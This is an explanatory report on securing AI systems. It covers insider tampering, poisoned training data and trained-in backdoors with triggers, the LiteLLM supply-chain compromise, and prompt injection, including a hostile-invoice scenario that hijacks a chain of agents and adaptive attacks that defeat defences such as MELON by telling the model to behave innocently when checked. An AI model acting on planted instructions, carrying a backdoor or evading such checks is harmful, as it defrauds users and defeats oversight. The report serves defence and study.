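An insider who can alter a system can often alter its records as well. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next. An insider could recalculate every later hash, but anyone with a copy of a recent original hash could still detect the forgery. The log should therefore be kept by another department or an outside company that has its own administrators.

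Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storing records so that no one can rewrite them. They want release logs to list the people who approved a model, the tests they ran and the behaviour they intended. A full training history would be harder to keep because it would need a snapshot of the model at every step, which they expect would overwhelm storage.

A log contains only what reaches it. If the administrator borrows a colleague's password, the log will preserve the wrong name perfectly.

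### Published prompts and protected whistleblowers

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders do some of the checking. According to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), in November 2025 Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not publish those for their leading systems.

The company still decides what the public sees. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it blamed a prompt with a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. He recommended that xAI replace its manual process with one that updates the public copy automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Publication did help with a different problem that month. Grok 4 had been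 searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions, and Willison could link to the exact line xAI added to stop it.

A prompt is only one way to steer a model. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training could explain this, whether or not anyone intended it. In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta warns that publishing prompts could be "transparency theater" and wants companies to disclose manual adjustments to a model's behaviour as well.

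Colleagues may notice things that don't appear in logs or published prompts, such as a manager pressing an engineer to skip a review. They need a way to report them to someone outside that manager's control, and protection from dismissal if they do. An engineer who accuses a superior may also need anonymity and a contract that doesn't forbid talking to regulators. Some accusations will be mistaken or spiteful, so investigators should check them against the logs before acting.

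### RAND's security levels

The best-known scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute. They identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* describes SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 against crime syndicates or insiders, and SL5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. According to RAND, companies could immediately give fewer people access to the weights, set up insider threat programmes and have outside teams simulate attacks.

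The report is mainly about theft, and defences against theft only partly protect against corruption. Limits on outgoing traffic help against theft because a thief has to get a very large file out of the data centre, but an insider can corrupt the model without moving the file. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable scale for tampering. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* has since proposed a national programme that would include personnel security and cover malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. For now, a company's claim to have reached SL3 is little evidence of whether one of its engineers could slip examples into the training data.

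### When the insider runs the company

These measures work best when an organization's leaders want to catch the insider, but the leaders may themselves be the insiders. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the internal review. Requiring two approvers also does little to constrain a chief executive who can dismiss both.

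A chief executive's order can plausibly authorise a policy that the company states openly, even an unpopular one. It is much less plausible that an order authorises a loyalty the executive hides from the board, the staff and the customers, since none of them had a chance to object.

One answer is an outside audit. Conversation alone revealed little in Lamerton and Roger's experiment, so the auditors would need to see the training data and preferably the weights. Lamerton and Roger propose repeating the same tests with many possible principals and comparing the results. The number of tests grows quickly, because every pairing of a principal with a possible trigger needs its own, but the auditors would at least know whose names to try, and a list of one company's executives is short. The leadership could still give the auditors a clean copy of the model, so they should check that its hash matches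 that of the model customers use.

Public records are another remedy, because executives cannot secretly change a prompt or a hash that outsiders have already saved. Neither remedy works without some cooperation from the company, and companies have a poor record of accountability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI companies on governance and accountability. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B, and four companies, including xAI, received an F. Customers can partly protect themselves by buying from several developers, as *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to do. The agenda also asks developers to apply their access rules to executives.

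### The cost in speed and trust

Every extra approval delays harmless changes along with corrupt ones. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their measures slow developers down, and that companies fail to adopt them for this reason. Dividing up the teams that filter training data may also lead to worse filters, because most people see only part of the process, and it gives more power to the few who see all of it.

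A firm can limit the extra work by requiring two approvals only for changes that affect every user or alter the checks themselves. In an emergency, one person should be able to restore the last approved version alone, because others have already reviewed it, but anything new should still wait for a second approval. An insider could abuse this exception to undo a security repair, so the system should alert a second person whenever someone uses it.

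The damage to trust is harder to limit. Employees who feel suspected may stop admitting their mistakes, and the firm then loses the reports it relies on to find insider error. Controls cause less resentment when they apply to everyone, including the chief executive. They can also protect honest staff. If a payment goes astray, a clerk whose change carried a second signature can show that she did not act alone.

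## Poisoned training data and tampered components

An organisation whose staff are all trustworthy can still run a corrupted system, because it builds on data, models and software that outsiders made. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that machine learning depends on three shared resources (software tools, pretrained models and training datasets) and that tampering with one can affect every product built on it. Agents also use skills and tool servers. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A tool server is a program, often run by another company, that offers agents actions such as searching a database.

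Someone can deliberately corrupt an AI system without entering the organisation by tampering with its training data or components. A tampered component stays in the system until somebody replaces it.

The simplest method is to hide ordinary malware in a component. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The attackers used a file format that can run code while it loads, so a developer only had to open the file to run the malware. Malicious models that exploited the same weakness were still appearing a year later.

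A scanner can find hostile code in a file, but not a backdoor that an attacker has trained into the model.

### How poisoning produces a backdoor

Data poisoning means adding or changing training examples so that a model learns something its developers did not intend. It can make the model worse or plant a backdoor.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If poisoned examples in the training data always follow an odd phrase with the same kind of text, the model learns that pairing. The rest of the data doesn't contain the phrase, so training on it does little to correct the pairing. The trained model continues as the poisoned examples did when the phrase appears in its input, but otherwise behaves normally.

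### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The test used models trained from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common standard for efficient training, so the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

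The researchers randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to teach the models to produce gibberish after the trigger. To check whether the results depended on the amount of clean text, the researchers also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and double the standard amount. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

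The researchers measured success by perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a random draw from 50 equally likely options. They compared the perplexity of each model's output on 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the data.

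In two smaller experiments, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned two chat models to obey harmful requests only when a trigger followed. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly and at different rates depending on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

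The main result covers only a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure and does limited harm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study did not test whether 250 documents could make a model steal data, and that its largest model was much smaller than the leading ones. Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty has been getting their pages into a developer's dataset. An attacker who could guarantee a place for one page could make that page longer.

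### From gibberish to actions

By October 2026, researchers had shown that poisoned web text can make an agent take actions. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The attack was meant to make the agent download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled whenever a trigger appeared. The attacker could change that program at any time without further access to the model.

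They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary-looking folder name that could already exist on the target's computers. The table gives the share of test requests for which the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary folder name | Rare string |
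|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one test makes the attack look more reliable than it is in a single attempt. If every request were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7%. The average could be higher if some requests were more vulnerable than others. Still, the attacker needs only one success, and a busy agent may come across the same folder hundreds of times.

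All three models were trained on the same amount of poisoned data, so the larger ones were more vulnerable to the same attack. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare pairing through later training. Their largest model is still small, so the trend may not continue to the leading models.

At a 0.1% share of the training data, this attack also used 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly 240 times as much text as the 250 documents in the gibberish attack. The largest model still produced the command occasionally when the share fell to 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the 420,000 in the gibberish attack. An attacker who can poison only a small amount of text might therefore be able to plant a harmful behaviour, but not make it occur reliably.

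The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5% against 58.3% for the largest). Overall quality is a poor warning sign of poisoning, even when poison reduces it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share of its training data. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do and did not test backdoors. The relative rise, Δ, roughly followed Δ = C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 1, cutting the share from 1% to 0.00016% would make the rise about 6,000 times smaller, too small for any routine test to detect.

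### Why random testing misses a trigger

The sampling formula used for insider errors, 1 − (1 − p)^n, depends on p, the share of tested outputs that show the fault. If the trigger never occurs in the tests, p is zero, so the chance of catching the backdoor is also zero, however many outputs are tested. The invoice firm could run five million old invoices through its reading agent without detecting a backdoor triggered by a phrase that an attacker will first print on an invoice next year.

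Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. Trying all 26^10 (about 141 trillion) strings of ten lower-case letters would take about four and a half years at a million tests per second, and a tester wouldn't know the trigger's length. Near misses don't help either. When Souly and colleagues tried phrases that resembled the real trigger, their poisoned models behaved normally.

An ordinary-looking trigger is different because its target may set it off by accident. A public test would probably not include one company's folder names, but that company could test the agent on a copy of its own files. If each attempt that involves the right folder has an 8% chance of producing the attacker's command, 50 such attempts have about a 98% chance of producing it at least once. The tests should run on an isolated machine that holds no real passwords, and someone has to check which commands the agent tried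 to run.

### The LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026

Tampered software can spread much faster than a poisoned model. LiteLLM is a widely used program that provides one interface to many companies' AI models, so it often holds developers' access keys for all of those companies. On 21 October 2026, its maker published a version containing malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the company's own account.

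The attack began on 27 May, when someone at the company published a file by mistake that contained the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the key had to be cancelled, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform, where the agents used a GitHub credential belonging to the owner of the company's GitHub account. The agents only needed permission to propose code changes, but the credential gave the attacker control of every project.

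The attacker then stole the credentials of two engineers and tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious source. That change needed an approval the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's credential to switch the restriction off. Publishing a release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to allow more frequent releases, so any two engineers could publish together. The attacker started the release with one stolen account and approved it with another. Wang notes that the owner's credential could have removed this rule too.

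The malicious version went out at about 11:40 UTC, and the company noticed shortly before 13:00. By 13:23 it had blocked the version on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store of Python software, and by 14:20 it had removed the last copies from other stores. According to the security company Wiz, people and automated systems downloaded the package about 49,000 times in that period (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). One organisation may account for many downloads, so this is not a count of victims.

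On an infected machine, the malware ran whenever any Python program started, even one that had nothing to do with LiteLLM. It collected passwords and keys for cloud services, software development tools and the AI companies whose models LiteLLM connects to. Within about four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

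It was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, attackers had released a corrupted version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM's build system automatically installed the newest Trivy, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. This gave the attackers a publishing credential, which they used to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the cycle in which attackers use keys stolen from one project's users to corrupt the next project.

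### Signed provenance

A digital signature shows that whoever controls a particular private key approved this exact file. A signed provenance record also identifies the source code and build system that produced the file.

A signature proves where a file came from, but not that it is safe, as the two LiteLLM attacks show. In March, the attackers used a stolen credential to upload their versions, bypassing the normal release process. PyPI now offers signed records that let users detect such an upload, and LiteLLM has since adopted the publishing method that supplies them. The same check would have passed in October because, according to LiteLLM, its own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

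The company replaced its signing key two days after the October attack, and in November it stopped using a stored key. An attacker can no longer steal the key, but one who controls the release system can still get a valid signature.

The same limit applies to models and data. A developer's signature on a model shows that nobody swapped the file on its way to the customer. If the developer unknowingly trained the model on poisoned web pages, the signature will be valid even though the model contains a backdoor. A dataset's publisher can record a hash of every page so that users can detect later changes, but a page that was poisoned before then will still match its hash.

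### Pinned versions

Pinning means naming the exact version of each component to install, so that each installation uses the same file as the last one instead of the newest release. During the March attack, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times in two and a half hours. PyPI compared this with normal traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version automatically. Installations pinned to an older version did not receive the malware.

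Developers should pin a component by its file's hash rather than its version name, because whoever controls the store may be able to attach the name to a different file. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that in March the attackers redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on a Trivy component to their own code. In October even the label "main-stable" led to an infected copy of LiteLLM, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*.

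Pinning a software version also preserves its flaws. A firm that had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 avoided the March malware but kept a security hole that LiteLLM's developer didn't fix until version 1.83.7.

The invoice firm can pin a skill, because a skill is a set of files, but it can't pin a tool server run by another company, which can change the program at any time. The firm can save the tool descriptions it approved and have its agents stop if a description changes, but this won't reveal a change in what the server does if the description stays the same.

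### Inspecting the data

Inspecting training data can remove poison before a model learns from it. The gibberish documents should be easy to find because random tokens look nothing like normal text, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, which gives a filter much less to detect.

Reading a sample of the training data doesn't work at this scale. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the largest model in the 2025 study trained on about 260 million documents, and only one in a million was poisoned. Lamerton and Roger's automated rater did find a planted conversation in a random sample of 100, but about 3% of their data was planted.

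A filter can check every document. If it wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand, it will flag about 260,000 clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones, too many for people to investigate. But the developer can delete everything the filter flags and lose only 0.1% of the data. The filter might stop the attack even if it misses some poisoned documents. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work, so removing 150 of the 250 might have been enough. An attacker who expected this could plant 625 documents, of which 250 would get through a filter that catches 60% of them.

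Only the developer can inspect the training data. The invoice firm, which uses a model somebody else trained, has to rely on the developer's word or on an outside auditor's.

### Searching a model for backdoors

A defender can search a model for signs of a backdoor before a trigger occurs. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that detect poisoned models, pick out inputs that contain a trigger or retrain a model to behave normally. These methods need access to the weights and a small set of clean examples. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually has no access to the weights.

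A search that finds no backdoor shows only that the method used did not detect one. The timing of a search also matters. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack rarely worked straight after the first stage of training, even when the trigger was present, because the model had not yet learned to follow requests in the agent's format. The backdoor emerged once training on clean data taught the model that format. A company that downloads an unfinished model, tests it and then trains it into an agent would have to test it again after that training.

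Compression can have a similar effect. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and Smith and Ingram cite attacks in which this conversion activates the hidden behaviour. A compressed copy may therefore be compromised even if the original model passed its tests.

### Waiting before updating

Delayed adoption means not installing anything published within the last few days. PyPI suggests three days as an example. Users who followed this rule would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI blocked the malicious versions within hours. A version that is older than the cutoff could still be malicious if nobody has reported it yet.

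Waiting before installing a new version works because other people install it first or scan it for malware, and some of them notice a problem. Whether they notice can depend on luck. Someone noticed the March malware in LiteLLM because a mistake in it used up all the memory on a user's computer, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. A more careful attacker could write malware that does nothing for the first week.

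Waiting also delays security fixes. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can quickly use a published fix to develop an attack on anyone who hasn't installed it. Some update tools therefore exempt security fixes from the delay. The exemption makes sense, but an attacker who can pass off a malicious release as a security fix may avoid the delay.

A few days' delay does little to protect against poisoned training data. If a backdoored model's trigger is a phrase only the attacker knows, thousands of customers can use the model for a year without a complaint.

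## Attacks delivered through a system's inputs

Unlike poisoned training data, an adversarial attack leaves the system unaltered. The attacker controls only some of what the system reads or sees, such as an email, a web page, an image or a reply from a tool. Checking hashes won't reveal the attack, because every file at the invoice firm can match its approved version while the paying agent sends money to a fraudster.

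### Adversarial examples

Researchers first studied these attacks on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model misclassifies it. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which tiny change to each pixel would push the model towards a wrong answer, make all the changes at once, and repeat the process. A person may see no difference between the original image and the altered one.

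Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers repeatedly broke defences others had published at leading conferences, using variants of simple, known attacks.

The same methods worked less well on language models because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed by a small amount, and replacing one word can affect the output unpredictably. However, it is easier for attackers to address a language model in plain language.

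### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens. The markers that show where each part begins are also tokens. The model learns in training to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing guarantees that it will treat a sentence in a document as information rather than as an instruction. Database programmers solved a similar problem by sending commands and users' data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command, but language models have no such separation.

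An agent cannot ignore every instruction from outside. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a tool's documentation, which has to influence the agent for it to use the tool. An invoice also includes instructions, such as when to pay and which reference to quote. The model has to judge which instructions to follow, and prompt injection exploits mistakes in that judgement.

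*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) separates attacks on an agent's control flow from attacks on its data flow. An attack on control flow makes the agent do a different task, such as editing the supplier record instead of reading an invoice. An attack on data flow leaves the task unchanged but supplies false content, such as the wrong account number. This kind of attack needs no hidden instruction and can fool a human clerk just as well.

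### A hostile invoice and four honest agents

Suppose a fraudster emails the firm an invoice in a real supplier's name. Hidden text in the file describes a change of bank account as a routine step required before processing.

1. The receiving agent saves the attachment. Anybody may send the firm an invoice, so this breaks no rule.
2. The reading agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the account. The hidden text misleads it into adding a request to update the supplier record.
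3. The checking agent receives the request from an agent whose messages it is set up to accept. It updates the record, compares the invoice with it and finds that the account numbers match.
4. The paying agent receives a valid approval for an account on record and sends the money.

Only the reading agent processed the hostile text. When it rewrote that text as its own request, the request counted as coming from an authorised agent. Yang and colleagues call this pattern control-flow hijacking. They point out that summarising, translating or delegating can each remove information about origin and purpose that a later check would need.

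Each handoff looks valid, so a reviewer can detect the fraud only by tracing the payment all the way back to the email. The account number came from an outsider's attachment, and nobody authorized to change supplier accounts had asked for the change.

This version of the attack works only if the checking agent can edit the supplier record. Without that permission, the attack fails at the third step, even though the hidden text misled the reading agent. Least privilege therefore limits attacks as well as mistakes, but the fraudster can try again with a different aim, such as inflating the amount. Hidden text can also make an agent copy it into outgoing messages, which spreads the attack as contamination.

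### Success rates against current models

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker gets the agent to do what they want. Developers reported progress on it in 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

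The security company Gray Swan runs a public competition in which people try to hijack AI agents. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks replayed from this competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The team, at Google DeepMind, built a stronger attacker to test whether these low rates meant the problem was solved.

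In each of 100 test scenarios, an agent used tools to carry out a user's request, and the attacker could alter the result of the last tool call. The attacker tried to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the request. In one scenario, the attacker wanted an agent booking a tutoring session to record somebody's blood pressure and heart rate. An attack counted as successful only if the agent chose the tool the attacker intended and filled in almost exactly the intended values.

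The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents working in pairs. Each agent could test 20 versions of the hostile text per scenario, for a total of 320 tries, and could see how the target responded and share notes with the other agents. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash and the stronger one on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Target model | Weaker attacker, 150 tries | Stronger attacker, 150 tries | Stronger attacker, 320 tries |
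|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the rest, but it had a perfect score in one column and failed a third of the time in another. With only 100 scenarios, a perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The Gemini models also ran without Google's additional defences, so a customer's Gemini agent should be harder to hijack than the table indicates.

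### Why the rates cannot be compared

In a second experiment, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash on AgentDojo, an older benchmark for agents that use tools. The model failed in only 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 99 of 100 in the first experiment. However, AgentDojo's attack goals are openly malicious, Google's outside defences were switched on, and the attacker ran on a different model and had about 25 tries. Nobody can say how much each of these differences contributed to the lower rate.

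Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. VentureBeat summarised Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. Some tasks must therefore have been easy to hijack while others resisted almost every attempt, so neither figure could have been calculated from the other.

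The risk also depends on the setting. The extra safeguards lowered the 78.6% to 57.1%, but in a restricted coding environment the same model resisted all 200 attempts without those safeguards. A buyer who saw only the coding figure would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model use a bank's website.

Studies also define a successful attack differently. One counts a leaked password, another a fixed phrase in the output, and another a completed action. The attack success rate gives a hijacked calendar entry the same weight as a hijacked payment. An agent that refused every task would score 0%, so the rate means little without the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

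The average success rate of attacks can also differ from the rate in the cases that matter most to a particular firm. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that attacks succeed considerably more often when the user's request is vague. An agent told to "deal with today's post", for example, has more room to accept a hidden instruction than one told to "pay this invoice if it matches the order". Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that the studies they reviewed mostly tested single agents, so a firm that runs several connected agents will find few published rates that describe its situation.

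### Testing with attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked strong because their designers tested them against a fixed list of known attacks. Real attackers can study a defence and change their approach. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

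In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote a batch of hostile texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

A defence called MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action both times, the tool results probably prompted it, and MELON flags the action. The automated attack beat MELON 76% of the time without details of how it works. When given those details, the attack adapted by telling the model to behave innocently when summarising, a trick that a fixed list of older attacks would not have contained.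 Its success rate rose to 95%.

An adaptive test can still mislead if the attacker is weak. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injection, tested its own models with an automated attacker. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as a good result because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". Gemini 4 Argon's perfect score against the weaker attacker should be read with the same caution.

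People were better attackers than AI in 2025, but by late 2026 their attacks had almost stopped working on the most robust models, while attacks by groups of AI agents still succeeded. Kurakin and colleagues found that the stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. A test result therefore goes out of date even if the system doesn't change, so a firm should repeat its tests when stronger models become available to attackers.

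Testers should also decide what the attacker can see. When the weaker attacker could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, it succeeded in 8% of scenarios, up from 0% without that access. Operators need that reasoning to monitor their agents, but they have good reason to keep it from outsiders.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on examples of prompt injection so that it learns to continue with the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with Gemini and reported that attacks succeeded much less often, with little effect on the model's normal work. It also said that "no model is completely immune" and that the aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive.

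Training on a fixed collection of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, failed against 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks and 96% of the adaptive attacks that Nasr and colleagues wrote. They point to image classifiers, where training helped only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training of that kind. OpenAI trained one model to find attacks and used those attacks to make other models more robust, partly because its latest models had already reached top scores on the common tests. Google's models have improved too. With 150 tries, the stronger attacker's success rate fell from 97% against Gemini 3.6 Flash to 13% against Gemini 4 Argon. The models differ in general ability as well as in training, so the whole improvement can't be credited to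 training against injection. The invoice firm benefits either way without doing any work, but a 13% rate is far too high for it to rely on the model alone to protect its bank account from instructions in a stranger's email.

### Filters

A filter examines text before the agent reads it or after the agent replies. Google says that Gemini in Google Workspace warns the user about suspicious content and may leave out the malicious part or refuse to use any of the content.

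Input filters often miss hostile text that looks like ordinary business writing. Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors and got past three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One successful text resembled a note about company policy on rescheduling meetings. A filter strict enough to catch such notes would also block many genuine ones, and combining several filters did not solve the problem. Filters do stop careless or opportunistic attackers, and they are easy to install.

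Checking outputs can work better when the check looks for something definite. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defenses meant to stop a model from revealing secrets, against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that succeeded was ordinary program code that inspected each reply before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

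That result concerns leaked secrets, which a program can search for. A program can't search for payments the firm would not have wanted, but it can check the destination account against a list. The invoice firm could have its bank refuse payments to any account that a named employee has not approved, and no wording in an invoice would change that check. The firm would then need to protect the procedure for adding accounts to the list, since the fraudster will target it next.

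### Confirmation before consequential acts

An agent can also ask a person before it does something that could be harmful or irreversible. According to Blockchain News, when there is a suspected attempt to send a user's conversation data to a third party, ChatGPT shows the user exactly what would be sent and transfers it only if the user approves.

People approve too readily, as Anthropic's test with planted commands showed, and an attacker makes this worse by using reassuring words. If the invoice firm's confirmation screen shows the agent's own summary, the clerk may be reading the fraudster's explanation of why the account changed. The screen should show facts from a source the fraudster can't write to, such as the account the firm last paid and the date the account last changed.

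A system that waits for a user's approval also needs to check that the approval came from the user. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found this check missing in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a click before starting one of nine built-in tasks, but never checked that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge the click with six lines of code and have the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold considered the flaw more serious for users who had told the assistant to act without asking, because the reading then happened silently.

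### CaMeL and the separation of data from control

Training, filters and confirmation all depend on somebody or something recognising an attack. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, tries to make recognition unnecessary by keeping untrusted text away from the decision about what to do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) outlines its parts. They work as follows:

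1. A privileged model reads the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan as a short computer program. It never sees any document, web page or tool result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program one step at a time.
3. When a step needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text and returns the value. This model has no tools, so it can't act on anything it reads.
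4. The interpreter labels every value with its source, and values calculated from it inherit the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security rules that people have set, and blocks the call if the rules forbid it.

Suppose a clerk at the invoice firm asks such a system to pay every invoice that matches its purchase order. The system would plan to read the invoice, look up the supplier's account in the supplier record, compare the amount with the order, and pay. Hidden text in the invoice can't add a step that edits the supplier record, because the plan was made before any model opened the file. If the fraudster relies on a false account number instead, the number is labeled as coming from an email, and a rule that allows payments only to accounts from the supplier record would block the payment.

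Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, which normally makes such a result weak evidence, but CaMeL's main protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the text. *AutoDojo*, which adapts its attacks, also found that some defences still protect the agent, especially those that apply principles from system security.

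A planner that can't read documents completes seven fewer tasks in every hundred, and the lost tasks are those whose steps depend on what a document says. It can't handle "do what the attached letter asks", for example, because the right steps are in the letter. A firm whose agents mostly repeat a known procedure, as the four invoice agents do, would lose few tasks, while a general assistant that has to work out its next step from what it has just read would lose more.

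Even with separation, the quarantined model may be tricked into reporting the wrong amount, and the firm will pay it if the rules allow amounts from attachments. How much protection the system gives therefore depends on the rules, which somebody has to write. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, and that some of its features make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

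Progent, another defence that enforces rules outside the agent's model, can use a language model to write them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies that model as the one part an attacker can still try to manipulate. Progent's designers tested such attacks and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. These rates are low, but the firm could avoid the risk entirely for payments by having a person write the few rules that payments need.

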